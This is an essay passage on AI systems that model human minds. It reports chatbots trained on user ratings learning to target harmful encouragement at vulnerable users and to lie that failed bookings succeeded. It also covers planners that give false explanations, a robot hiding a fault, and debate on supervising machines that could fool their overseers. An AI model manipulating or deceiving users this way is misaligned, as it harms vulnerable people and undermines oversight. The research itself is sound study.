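An average can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal data made an LLM 30 points more persuasive with 2 per cent of listeners and no more persuasive with the rest, the average would rise by only 0.6 points. Researchers might dismiss that rise as negligible, but the effect on the 2 per cent would still be useful to somebody looking for people to exploit.

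Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of targeting without anybody asking for it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other LLMs. In one setting, these users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, about temptations such as drugs or theft, and gave it a thumbs up if it encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

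Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users vulnerable. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everybody else proper advice. The descriptions did not have to say that a user was gullible, because the chatbot could learn to use other differences between the two groups.

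A system can get more thumbs up by targeting harmful encouragement at the users who like it. Suppose ordinary users give honest advice a thumbs up 70 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 10 per cent of the time, while the vulnerable 2 per cent of users give honest advice a thumbs up 30 per cent of the time and harmful encouragement 90 per cent of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs up from all users |
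|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone honestly | 69.2% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable users | 70.4% |

A chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart would get far more approval by being honest with all of them. Harmful encouragement raises approval only if the chatbot can recognise the people it works on. The developer would then see approval rise by about one percentage point and would probably be pleased.

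The usual tests wouldn't reveal the problem either. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as before training. Williams and colleagues compare what it had learned to a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, in this case a vulnerable user.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the chatbot's test scores. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. It failed in a setting where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through when trained without the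 filter, but with the filter it stopped lying and began to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This behaviour is much harder for a filter to catch because a remark about the weather may be true.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it often justified deceiving the user for the same purpose. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent.

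The harmful behaviour also appeared when the researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance what the vulnerable ones would reward. For evidence from real people, they cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose code has since turned out to contain serious bugs. The simulations show that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit a small vulnerable group if one exists, but they don't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

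### When it pays to change what people want

The vulnerable users in the therapy setting already wanted encouragement. A system can also get better ratings by changing what people want, and an objective that treats their preferences as fixed can reward it for doing so.

Suppose a news app chooses one article a week for a reader and tries to earn the highest total rating over ten weeks. At first she rates calm analysis 6 out of 10 and angry commentary 4. After she reads one angry piece, her tastes change, and she rates angry commentary 9 and analysis 2 from then on. Ten weeks of analysis would earn 60 points. Ten weeks of angry commentary would earn 4 points for the first article and 81 for the other nine, a total of 85, so the app does best by making her angry, even though all her ratings are sincere. A designer who assumes her tastes are fixed would expect the angry commentary to earn only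 40 points and would wrongly think the objective was safe.

The app doesn't need to understand any of this. If its developers train it by trial and error, training will reinforce whatever came before high ratings, much as Harold's smiles reinforce Grace's choice of phrase. The robot in an assistance game does plan, but it assumes that the human's preferences are fixed and tries to discover them. If its own choices changed her tastes, it would mistake her new behaviour for evidence of what she had wanted all along.

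Williams and colleagues included a similar setting, in which simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who tried it enjoyed it at first and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic but note that a chatbot might learn through training which real users would react that way.

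A developer could score the app by the tastes the reader had at the start. Ten weeks of anger would then be worth only 40 points, and the app would have no reason to change her. But it would also get no credit for introducing her to a subject she came to love. The developer could instead reward the app only for her next rating, so that it gains nothing by preparing her to give higher ratings later. In the example, it would choose analysis every week. Some researchers expect manipulation to be worst when training rewards results over a long period. But rewarding only short-term results doesn't stop a system from exploiting weaknesses people already have, and the chatbots in these experiments learned their harmful behaviour from conversations of just one or two exchanges.

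### The same ability in a teacher or a friend

Good teachers also plan changes in other people's minds. Ho and colleagues list teaching among the main uses of theory of mind, along with managing other people's feelings, such as trying to cheer up a friend who has been stuck in traffic. A mediator who can tell what each side fears might find an offer both could accept. A machine that could not plan changes in people's minds would be a poor tutor or carer.

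A teacher and a dishonest adviser may know the same person equally well, but the teacher can usually explain what she is doing and still have it work. A pupil can benefit from an exercise even after learning that her teacher chose it to expose a particular mistake. There are exceptions, such as encouraging a nervous pupil a little more warmly than her work deserves, and an assistant trained on approval would have a strong incentive to give that kind of encouragement too often.

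Modelling minds also helps people resist influence. Saad and colleagues trained detectors on Avalon, a game in which two of the five players secretly try to sabotage the group. The training material combined the players' remarks with an investigator's reasoning about what each suspect believed and wanted others to believe. The best detector was based on the small open model Qwen3-8B. In 25 games not used in training, it identified the saboteurs better than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5. In 20 games between people, all the trained detectors did better than the same model without the training. LLMs wrote nearly all the training dialogue to match tactics assigned in advance, so it may not reflect how people lie when a lot is at stake.

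An assistant with this skill could tell the freelancer that an adviser had left out the free service and had brought up the fine just before naming his price. To judge which sales tactics are likely to work on her, the assistant would need to know that she gives in when she is frightened, and the adviser would pay well for that information.

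## How modelling the observer can make a machine easier to understand

A machine can also model what people believe about the machine itself. When her assistant starts typing figures into the tax authority's form, the freelancer can't tell whether it is preparing a draft or about to file the return. An assistant that modelled only her goals and habits would miss her uncertainty, but one that also modelled what she can work out from the screen could start by saving a file marked "draft". That would make it easier for her to supervise, so modelling more of a person's mind doesn't always reduce their control.

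### Movements that show their goal

Much of the research on this concerns robots. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two ways a movement can be easy to understand. Predictable motion is what an observer expects once she knows the goal. Legible motion reveals the goal early to an observer who doesn't know it. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand side by side, the most predictable path is a straight line, but for much of the way that line could lead to either cup. Swinging out to the right makes the path longer but reveals the goal sooner.

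To choose a legible movement, the robot has to predict what the observer will infer. Dragan and colleagues assume that she does inverse planning on the robot and expects it to avoid wasted effort:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−wasted cost)

For any given cup, the wasted effort is the effort the robot has used so far, plus the least effort needed to reach the cup from its current position, minus the least effort needed to reach it from the start. The more effort the robot would have wasted if it wanted that cup, the less likely it is that the robot wants it.

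In an invented example, the arm starts 50 centimetres from the midpoint between two cups that are 20 centimetres apart, and the observer at first thinks it is equally likely to be reaching for either. The formula compares paths by length, and every 5 extra centimetres on the way to a cup divides that cup's weight by about 2.7. The table shows what the formula predicts she will think once the hand is 20 centimetres closer to the row of cups.

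| Path to the right-hand cup | Waste if the goal is the right-hand cup | Waste if the goal is the left-hand cup | Probability of the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 cm | 2.5 cm | 62% |
| Swings 12 cm to the right | 2.4 cm | 9.5 cm | 81% |
| Swings 30 cm to the right | 21.1 cm | 35.1 cm | 94% |

A designer can score a whole movement by averaging this probability over time, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out:

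Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments, when the observer most needs a clue.

The widest swing is the clearest of the three by this formula, but people may not agree. In studies with novices, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration helped only up to a point, after which the movement became confusing and people were less confident that they knew what the robot intended. They therefore limit how far the motion may depart from what an observer expects. One likely reason for the confusion is that the formula divides all the probability between the two cups, whereas a person can also conclude that the arm is going somewhere else or has broken down. A robot that relied too heavily on its model of the observer would become harder to understand as its legibility score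 rose.

Within that limit, the method seems to work. *Legibot* (2024) simulated a service robot making deliveries in a restaurant and found that people predicted its destination better when it planned legible routes, though more legible routes can make the robot less efficient. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier experiments found that legible motion also helped people give robots more informative feedback.

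More recent work concerns when robots should exaggerate their movements. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier learned method for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings were and for needing someone to set the amount of exaggeration by hand. An arm reaching for the only cup on a table, for example, doesn't need to swing out to show its goal. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty increases, and give way or ask for clarification when movement can't make their goal clear.

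A robot that can predict which cup an observer will think it is reaching for can also mislead her into expecting the wrong one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deception. People can soon discover this kind of deception in a robot arm, because the arm reaches one of the cups within seconds and they can see whether its early movements were a reliable sign. But when a machine explains its reasoning, people may never get to see whether the explanation was reliable.

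### Doing what people expect, or explaining the difference

A robot's plan can puzzle people even when each of its movements is clear. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes a machine that plans with two models. One is its own model of the task, including its goals and abilities. The other is its estimate of the human's version of that model, which may be out of date or wrong.

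In Kambhampati's example, a robot searches a damaged building for injured people while a commander directs it remotely. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest route, which the commander still expects it to take. It can clear the debris and take that route, which he calls explicable behaviour, or it can take another route and tell her about the debris.

A planner can compare these options by adding a penalty for surprising her:

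score = cost of the plan in the robot's own model + w × distance from the plan she expects

The machine chooses the plan with the lowest score, and w sets how much surprise matters. Suppose the expected route takes 15 minutes, including clearing the debris, the other route takes 9, and the two plans are 10 units apart. If w is 0.5, the other route scores 14 and the expected route 15, so the machine takes the other route. If w is 1, the other route scores 19, so the machine clears the debris. An explanation changes the scores by changing what she expects. If it takes a minute to give and removes the whole difference, the other route scores 10 and the machine chooses it in both cases.

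A machine can estimate the distance without a detailed model of the commander. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) uses labels that link each robot action to the task it seems to serve, and computes an explicability score between 0 and 1 from them. Kambhampati notes that a machine can learn to predict such labels.

Explicable behaviour gives people no reason to correct a mistaken belief, because the machine always does what they expect. The score leaves out this drawback. If the robot quietly clears the debris, the commander will go on believing that this part of the building is undamaged and may send people there, whereas an explanation would correct her belief.

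*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining as a search for changes to the human's model that would make the machine's plan the best one there too. The robot could send the commander everything it knows, but she would have to read it all, so it looks for the smallest set of changes that is enough. In this case, it only needs to tell her about the one blocked route and can leave out any debris that doesn't affect the choice.

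Whether an explanation is enough depends on what the listener already knows. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) compares this to a doctor explaining a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. With several listeners, a machine can look for one explanation that satisfies them all, or first find out what each knows. It can't choose explanations by size alone, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users preferred some explanations to others that the theory treats as equivalent. Kambhampati says people in his group's experiments gave each other the kind of explanation the method produces, and needed fewer explanations when the behaviour was already explicable.

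### When a false explanation fits better

These explanations are truthful only because the method rules out any change that conflicts with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, consider what could happen without that rule. A member of a rescue team takes a roundabout path because rubble blocks several places, and a teammate asks why. No single blockage explains the path, so the truthful explanation has to list them all. Falsely saying that a certain door is blocked would be enough to justify the whole path.

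Without the rule that explanations must be true, the shortest satisfactory explanation will sometimes be shorter. It can never be longer, because every true explanation is still available. A machine that looks for short, satisfying explanations therefore has a reason to lie whenever the truth is complicated. It doesn't need a hostile goal to do so, and a more accurate model of the listener helps it find a lie that works. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that such behaviour can arise from cooperation. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get her to eat healthily.

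Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of this and similar tricks. Some imagined playing them on a human teammate, some judged a robot that played them on a human, and some imagined playing them on a robot. Most people clearly approved or clearly disapproved. Those who imagined misleading a robot were more willing to do it, and about 60 per cent of them approved of the false explanation about the door. Approval generally fell when the teammate was likely to find out. The scenes were imagined, so the answers don't show how people would react to discovering that a real robot had lied to them.

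Another explanation in the survey, that the two halves of the building did not connect in the upper part of the map, was true but had played no part in the planning. Only 15 per cent of respondents with an imaginary human teammate objected to it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* sets a stricter standard, called soundness, which requires an explanation to give the real reason for a decision. If a lender says it refused a loan for lack of collateral, and the applicant then provides some, the lender should reverse the decision.

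Some unsound explanations are harmless. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a robot that solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula and explains the answer to its user with a simple figure. This doesn't harm the user, who may learn more from it. In a second example, the robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty, which hides a fault the robot's owner would want to know about.

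### Playing alongside a machine that models its partner

When a person and a machine work together, each may try to work out what the other is thinking, which researchers call mutual theory of mind. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps by having people prepare burgers with an AI agent in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Each person and agent shared narrow aisles and had to avoid doing the same job twice.

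The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In half of the games, the model regularly wrote a note about the player's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and used it to adjust the agent's plans. In the other half, it wrote no notes. Each person played three games with each version without knowing how the versions differed. The researchers also varied who could send messages. After they excluded people whose participation was incomplete or passive, 68 remained. The table gives the average of the players' best scores.

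| Who could send messages | Agent without notes on the player | Agent with notes on the player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Over all 68 people, average team performance works out at 171.5 without the notes and 171.3 with them. When the agent used the notes, people nevertheless agreed more strongly that it understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also agreed more strongly that they understood the agent, but this difference was half as large, below the usual threshold for a small effect.

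The notes may have been of little use. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues had both versions play ten games with a fixed computer partner. The version with notes averaged 136 points and the other 115.5, a difference they call conclusive. But scores varied so much from game to game that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

Messages made the teams do worse. Most people who could send messages rarely did, and they said sending them added to their workload. Most of those who received messages found them hard to follow while cooking and watched what the agent did instead. They tended to feel understood when the agent took on jobs that complemented theirs. These impressions were not very reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that most people noticed a difference between the two agents but couldn't accurately identify which one understood them better.

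These results favour showing intentions through actions, as a legible robot arm does, for fast tasks in a shared space. But they come from short online games with one small model, and a partnership lasting months might benefit more from notes on the player.

### Trust and justified trust

Dragan found that people who worked with a robot trusted it more and felt more comfortable when it moved predictably or legibly. But people can also trust a machine too much. Their trust is justified if they rely on the machine more when it is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong. If explanations lead people to accept 90 per cent of both good and bad advice, up from 70 per cent, people trust the machine more but are no better at telling good advice from bad.

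Legible motion justifies some of the trust it produces, because people who watch it can better predict where the robot is going. They can't tell from the motion whether the arm will grip the cup firmly, but an observer who feels at ease may assume that it will.

A convincing explanation is not always a good reason to trust a machine. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which LLMs gave people honest or deceptive explanations. According to the MIT Media Lab, the deceptive explanations made people believe false information more than they did without AI, and could be more persuasive than accurate ones. People who judge a machine by how convincing its explanations are may therefore trust it more when it misleads them.

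Misplaced trust can also be hard to correct. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* observes that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust. This saves time between old colleagues who have seen each other's work, but people who trust a machine because its explanations pleased them would ask fewer of the questions that might reveal their mistake.

People predict machines in much the same way as they predict each other. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, thinks this is one reason assistants such as Siri and Alexa frustrate their users. When a colleague says she intends to go to the bakery, others can plan around it, because her intention commits her to going and she will look for another route if the road is closed. Bridewell wants machines to have internal states that commit them to later actions in the same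 way. An LLM can write "I intend to" without any such commitment, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment noticed that the agent's messages did not match what it did. An explanation in familiar human terms is easy to follow, but it justifies trust only if something in the machine behaves as those terms lead people to expect.

### What decides whether the modelling helps

The rescue robot uses the same two models whether it is correcting the commander's map or deceiving her. Which it does depends first on its objective. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns against training a machine end to end on whichever explanations make users happy, because a misleading explanation can satisfy people if it fits what they want to hear. This repeats the independent-audit problem, because the explanation is fitted to the person who is supposed to use it as a check.

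A machine with a good objective still needs an accurate model of the observer. If the robot's model wrongly includes the commander knowing about the debris, the robot will take the other route without explanation and leave her puzzled. When the model leaves open what she knows, the robot can give an explanation that works for every version of her map the model allows, but the message will be longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents should also account for their partner's skill, since a skilled player may interpret the same action differently.

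People can't easily inspect a machine's objective or its picture of the observer from outside, so it matters a lot whether they can test what the machine tells them. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lets people question a plan by adding a condition to it. If the robot said that the left-hand door was blocked, the commander could ask for its best plan that goes through that door. If the planner answered from its own model, it would produce one, which would expose the lie. The freelancer could do something similar if her assistant said it recommended an adviser because he specialises in freelancers. She could ask it to choose again as if he didn't, and if it still put him first, she would know it had given her the wrong reason.

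These tests fail if the machine can answer both questions falsely. In a conventional planner, engineers can prevent this by making the program that answers questions use the same model that steers the robot. An LLM has no separate model that such a program could use. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, therefore argues that an AI system needs an explicit model of what it and its user both take for granted, built with conventional software so that engineers can prove things about it. This is easier for the map of a building than for the freelancer's beliefs about her taxes. For claims about the outside world, people can also check a source the machine doesn't control, as the commander could by having somebody try the door.

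## Designs that limit how much a machine models people

If people can't check how a machine uses information about their minds, its designers could try to limit that information. Some proposals would leave out human psychology almost entirely. Others would remove only one ability, such as inferring goals.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky has described a machine that would learn very little about people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI system that its designers have prevented from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads.

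Such a machine might predict that a crowd will head for the nearest exit without representing anyone in it as afraid. It could still understand materials and technology extremely well, which Yudkowsky thinks would be enough for some achievements of historic importance. But it would be of little use to the freelancer, because it would never notice that she was mistaken about her tax deadline.

A machine that can't model its programmers in detail would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. It would also be less likely to simulate a person so faithfully that the simulation could suffer. The restriction covers AI minds too, so the machine would find it harder to redesign itself and couldn't imagine in detail what a hostile superintelligence far away in the universe might want from it. Yudkowsky thinks the restriction might make the designers' work significantly easier, though they would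 still have to solve most of the other problems, such as getting the machine to accept correction.

The restriction would be hard to enforce. In one design, a machine that can rewrite its own program sends every question about minds to the approved models. It has to recognise all such questions, including those about things that people only partly affect, such as traffic or the price of copper. It also needs a test with no loopholes that rejects any computation that might amount to a person, but lets through enough harmless computations for the machine to work. It has to keep both safeguards whenever it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky would perhaps make one exception and allow a somewhat better model of what the programmers intend, as long as it isn't good enough to manipulate them with.

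Leaving out alien civilisations would be much easier. Nobody has seen any aliens, so a machine's model of everything else would still be accurate without them.

In the other design, the machine can't improve itself, its engineers understand all its algorithms, and human monitors approve each new subject before it may think about it. The monitors could refuse to approve the subject of manipulating programmers. But Yudkowsky points out that the machine might request a new subject involving people every second, or 86,400 times a day. If each request took ten minutes to check, 600 monitors would have to be on duty at all times.

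Arbital also includes a sceptical comment by Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the SmartVault example. He would find it shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thinks that would take both extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubts that the restriction would help much. If engineers can control a machine only until it starts thinking about people, he says, something is deeply wrong with their control, and that flaw will probably cause trouble in some other way.

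Christiano's second objection is convincing if engineers rely on the machine having the right goals. It is weaker if they rely on checking its work, because a machine that knows little about its judges is easier to check even when its goals are slightly wrong.

### The case for AI without human models

Kumar and Garrabrant want researchers to develop safe AI systems that use no human models, alongside those that do. In 2019, when they wrote, nearly every concrete engineering proposal for safe advanced AI had a human model built in. Their examples include assistance games and debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Work that avoided human models was mostly theoretical. They suggest converting some existing methods by replacing the person who gives feedback with a purely algorithmic check. They also want advanced AI to be less likely to learn about people by default, for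 instance by training it in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. LLM developers have instead trained their models on human text.

Their main reason is that people can audit such a system more independently. They give several others, the first of which is that ordinary programming mistakes may do more harm in a machine that knows what people care about, because a bug can change how the machine uses that knowledge. Suppose a bug reverses the sign of the machine's objective, so that it seeks whatever it should avoid. A machine meant to solve puzzles would then fail to solve them, while one meant to satisfy people would work to make them miserable.

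OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early LLM, on people's ratings of its text. A coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed a second part of the training objective, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The engineers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model could fail in this way only because it had learned something about what people dislike.

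Readers of Kumar and Garrabrant's post disagreed about how much this matters for powerful machines. One doubted that anybody would build a machine around a fixed mathematical description of human values that couldn't be corrected later, and saw no other way for a mistake about those values to be very bad. Others compared a machine whose only goal is paperclips with one whose goal is almost, but not quite, human happiness. The first might kill everybody for raw materials. The second might keep people alive and torment them, because its goal concerns the state of their brains. But the second might also treat people with some compassion, while the first would readily threaten them if that got it more paperclips. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim covers only the very worst outcomes, and it seems plausible for those, since a machine is unlikely to torment people by accident if its goal has nothing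 to do with them.

If a machine accurately represents what people value and tries to protect it, outsiders could also try to influence the machine by threatening those values. One commenter objected that this isn't a flaw, because anyone with goals is open to threats. Another pointed out that the machine's owners would have nothing to fear from such threats only if it didn't share their values, which would be worse.

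Kumar and Garrabrant's last two arguments assume that a machine is more likely to simulate something human-like if it models human preferences. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating simulated beings that can feel pain or pleasure. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might have whatever makes people matter morally, and a machine might run and delete thousands of such models for a task such as planning a railway. A commenter who expected alignment to succeed thought this less important because people would presumably discover the practice and end it fairly quickly, but any suffering before then could still matter morally.

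The other argument is that modelling people may produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that searches for a good way to predict them may end up with a component that also pursues goals, which may not be the ones its designers wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this risk only slightly.

A commenter suggested that another advantage of safeguards without human models is that they may fail for different reasons than safeguards with them. Confining a machine to a sealed computer, for example, does not depend on whether the machine has understood human values. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each with a 60 per cent chance of preventing a disaster. The chance that at least one works is 94 per cent if they fail independently, but only 60 per cent if they always fail together.

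### Would such a machine be any use?

Kumar and Garrabrant admit they don't know how people would put such a machine to good use. It might become excellent at proving theorems or building things atom by atom, but somebody would still have to turn those abilities into a better future. Explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, so researchers started asking machines to work out the rest.

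A commenter developed this objection by counting bits of information. Each bit about what people want halves the number of behaviours the machine has to choose between. With a million possible behaviours, twenty bits pick out the right one, while fifteen leave about thirty candidates. The most useful machine is therefore the one that gets the most bits and interprets them correctly, but such a machine already understands people well. The commenter compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the artificial companion in the film *Her*. A general rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" supplies only a few bits. The commenter feared that a rule strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would keep the machine from ever doing anything.

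One reply was that a machine doesn't have to do everything useful. Its designers need only a limit that excludes all dangerous behaviour but allows enough good behaviour to get the world through the most dangerous period. They might exclude all reasoning about people and still get better transistors, medical scanners and quantum computers. This answers the objection only if such technology is enough to get the world through that period, and nobody in the discussion showed how it would be.

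Another commenter doubted that a machine could avoid human models entirely, because practical concepts already reflect human interests. For example, a rule against side effects has to group similar states of the world together, so that breaking a vase counts as a side effect but moving a single air molecule doesn't. People choose these groups according to what they care about. The commenter suggested that only quantum field theory might be free of human influence, and wasn't sure even about that. Kumar and Garrabrant had made a milder version of this point, that even a set of puzzles contains some information about its designer.

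The reply was that researchers want to avoid particular dangers and don't need to remove every trace of humanity. If a definition of "human-independent" leaves only fundamental physics, they should choose another. That seems right, since a machine could learn hardly anything about deceiving its owner from the concept of a vase. But it could learn a good deal about people by combining many such traces, and another commenter warned that its designers would probably not notice, because people are bad at spotting their own assumptions.

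The third objection is that if human models make AI systems more useful, a developer who leaves them out will lose customers to one who doesn't. The commenter who counted bits saw two ways around this. Governments and companies could coordinate very strongly, or one developer could get so far ahead that it could prevent others from building dangerous machines even while using a weaker one itself. The second way would be difficult because the machine would have to help its owners change the world without being able to predict how the world would react.

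A reader of a later discussion asked why companies would choose any method but the one that gives the best results fastest and cheapest, and added that regulators would struggle to write rules about training methods because the differences between them are so technical. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had taken part in that discussion, replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives. He guessed Garrabrant would say that every plan includes some hard step, because things will go badly by default.

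### Supervising a machine that knows nothing about its supervisors

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a discussion meant partly to clarify the original post's claim that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A commenter had called this claim magical thinking. If a data scientist trained a simple statistical formula on police records to predict which crimes detectives will solve, nobody would worry that the formula was close to planning the perfect crime.

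Garrabrant explained that by "close" he meant hard for an overseer to tell apart, not likely to turn into one another. The police formula is therefore not a counterexample, since anyone can inspect it. He thought that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to tell whether a superintelligent machine was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether its thoughts about humans were helpful or manipulative. If the machine were restricted to science and engineering, overseers would only need to check whether it was thinking about humans.

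Such a machine could learn without human teachers, as programs have learned the board game Go by playing against themselves. Shah offered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can do some scientific work in this way. But engineers who grade only the results don't find out how the machine reached them, and it might have developed ways of thinking that nobody understands. They could instead grade each step of its reasoning, but the machine would then learn from the grades how its supervisors judge.

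Shah accepted this point, which he had not appreciated before the conversation. He guessed that marking each step might multiply the information about people in a physics machine by ten, a number he said he had made up. It might add 1 per cent in a marketing machine, which would already contain a great deal of information about people.

Designers therefore risk getting a machine whose thinking is alien to them if they don't supervise its reasoning, or one that can fool them if they do. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was worse, but he wanted more work on the first because so few people were doing it. Shah was more optimistic about supervision and thought people were very unlikely to succeed with machines that hardly modelled them.

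Shah also worried that the restricted machine might be the safer option only while it was somewhat cleverer than people. A far more intelligent machine with goals of its own could seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who controlled them. It might learn quickly and then turn on those people, and its designers would never have tried to give it good intentions towards anyone.

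Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a machine forever. He gave an example of a complete plan, which he called silly, in which the machine would turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains. People would then use both to run an enormous consultation among simulated humans. This would delay detailed modelling of people until a safer time, but the simulations would eventually model them more closely than any present system does.

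### Very well or not at all

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that if human modelling is a good idea, developers should do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, they shouldn't do it at all. They therefore want developers to decide between the two early on. This advice makes sense only if moderate modelling is worse than either extreme, and they say little to show that it is.

A machine that designs a city's transport could learn from a few dozen verdicts that its reviewers skim the chapter on fire safety. It would need to understand them far better to work out how they would weigh extra exits against a cheaper fare if they had thought about it carefully. This gives some reason to think that people's weaknesses are easier to learn than their considered wishes. If this is generally true, a rough model of people would bring most of the danger of modelling them and few of the benefits.

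Another reason, raised in the comments, is that developers who try to reduce the total amount of modelling may first remove the explicit parts, such as a stored profile, because those are the easiest to find. The machine would then model people less, but nobody could inspect the modelling that remained.

However, experiments with simple robots don't support modelling people "very well" as a general rule. Milli and Dragan found that a robot with a cruder model of its teachers often learned more from them than one with a more elaborate model. Developers also can't know that they have modelled people very well, because they can't separate people's wants from their mistakes by behaviour alone.

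Shah rates how much a machine models people on a scale from 0 to 10, and thinks its place on the scale depends mainly on its task. Designing transistors requires far less knowledge of people than selling them does, so he would like developers to direct AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, whatever training methods they use. A reader of the transcript proposed a different compromise, which would put no limit on a machine's physical skills but limit its understanding of people to that of a five-year-old. Five-year-olds can lie, but not very well, so overseers would probably catch such a machine lying more often than one with an adult's understanding.

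### Helping without guessing the goal

A designer could also remove one kind of modelling and keep the others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues (2024), describes an assistant that tries to give a person more control over what happens, without trying to infer what she wants. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, mentions a related idea from Franzmeyer and colleagues, who define altruism as maximising the number of states another agent could reach.

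Researchers call this kind of control empowerment. Myers and colleagues measure it by how much information a person's actions give about what happens later. Suppose a tax website has four buttons, and the freelancer is equally likely to press any of them. If a fault makes all four open the same page, her choice makes no difference and the measure is 0 bits. If the assistant repairs the site so that each button opens a different page, the measure rises to 2 bits. The assistant can do this without identifying which page she wants, but it still models her behaviour because it has to predict how her actions would affect the world.

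The measure also gives the assistant a reason not to steer her. If the assistant frightened her into always pressing the first button, her action would carry no information and the measure would fall to zero.

Myers and colleagues tested the method with simulated people in grid puzzles and in the cooking game Overcooked. They judged it by how well those people did at tasks nobody had described to the assistant. It did better than earlier methods of the same kind and could work in more complicated environments. The tests don't show how real people would feel about such help.

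An assistant that ignores goals can't tell valuable options from worthless ones. Suppose one door in a corridor is open, and the assistant has time to unlock either the one other door a woman needs or three doors to empty cupboards. Unlocking the door she needs would give her two choices, or 1 bit, while unlocking the cupboards would give her four, or 2 bits, so the assistant unlocks the cupboards. It may also resist decisions that are hard to reverse. Once the freelancer has filed her return, she can no longer choose what to put in it, so an assistant that valued only her options might keep putting off the filing. A designer would also have to decide whose options count, since one person can gain control at the expense of others.

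### Taking the subject out of the training data

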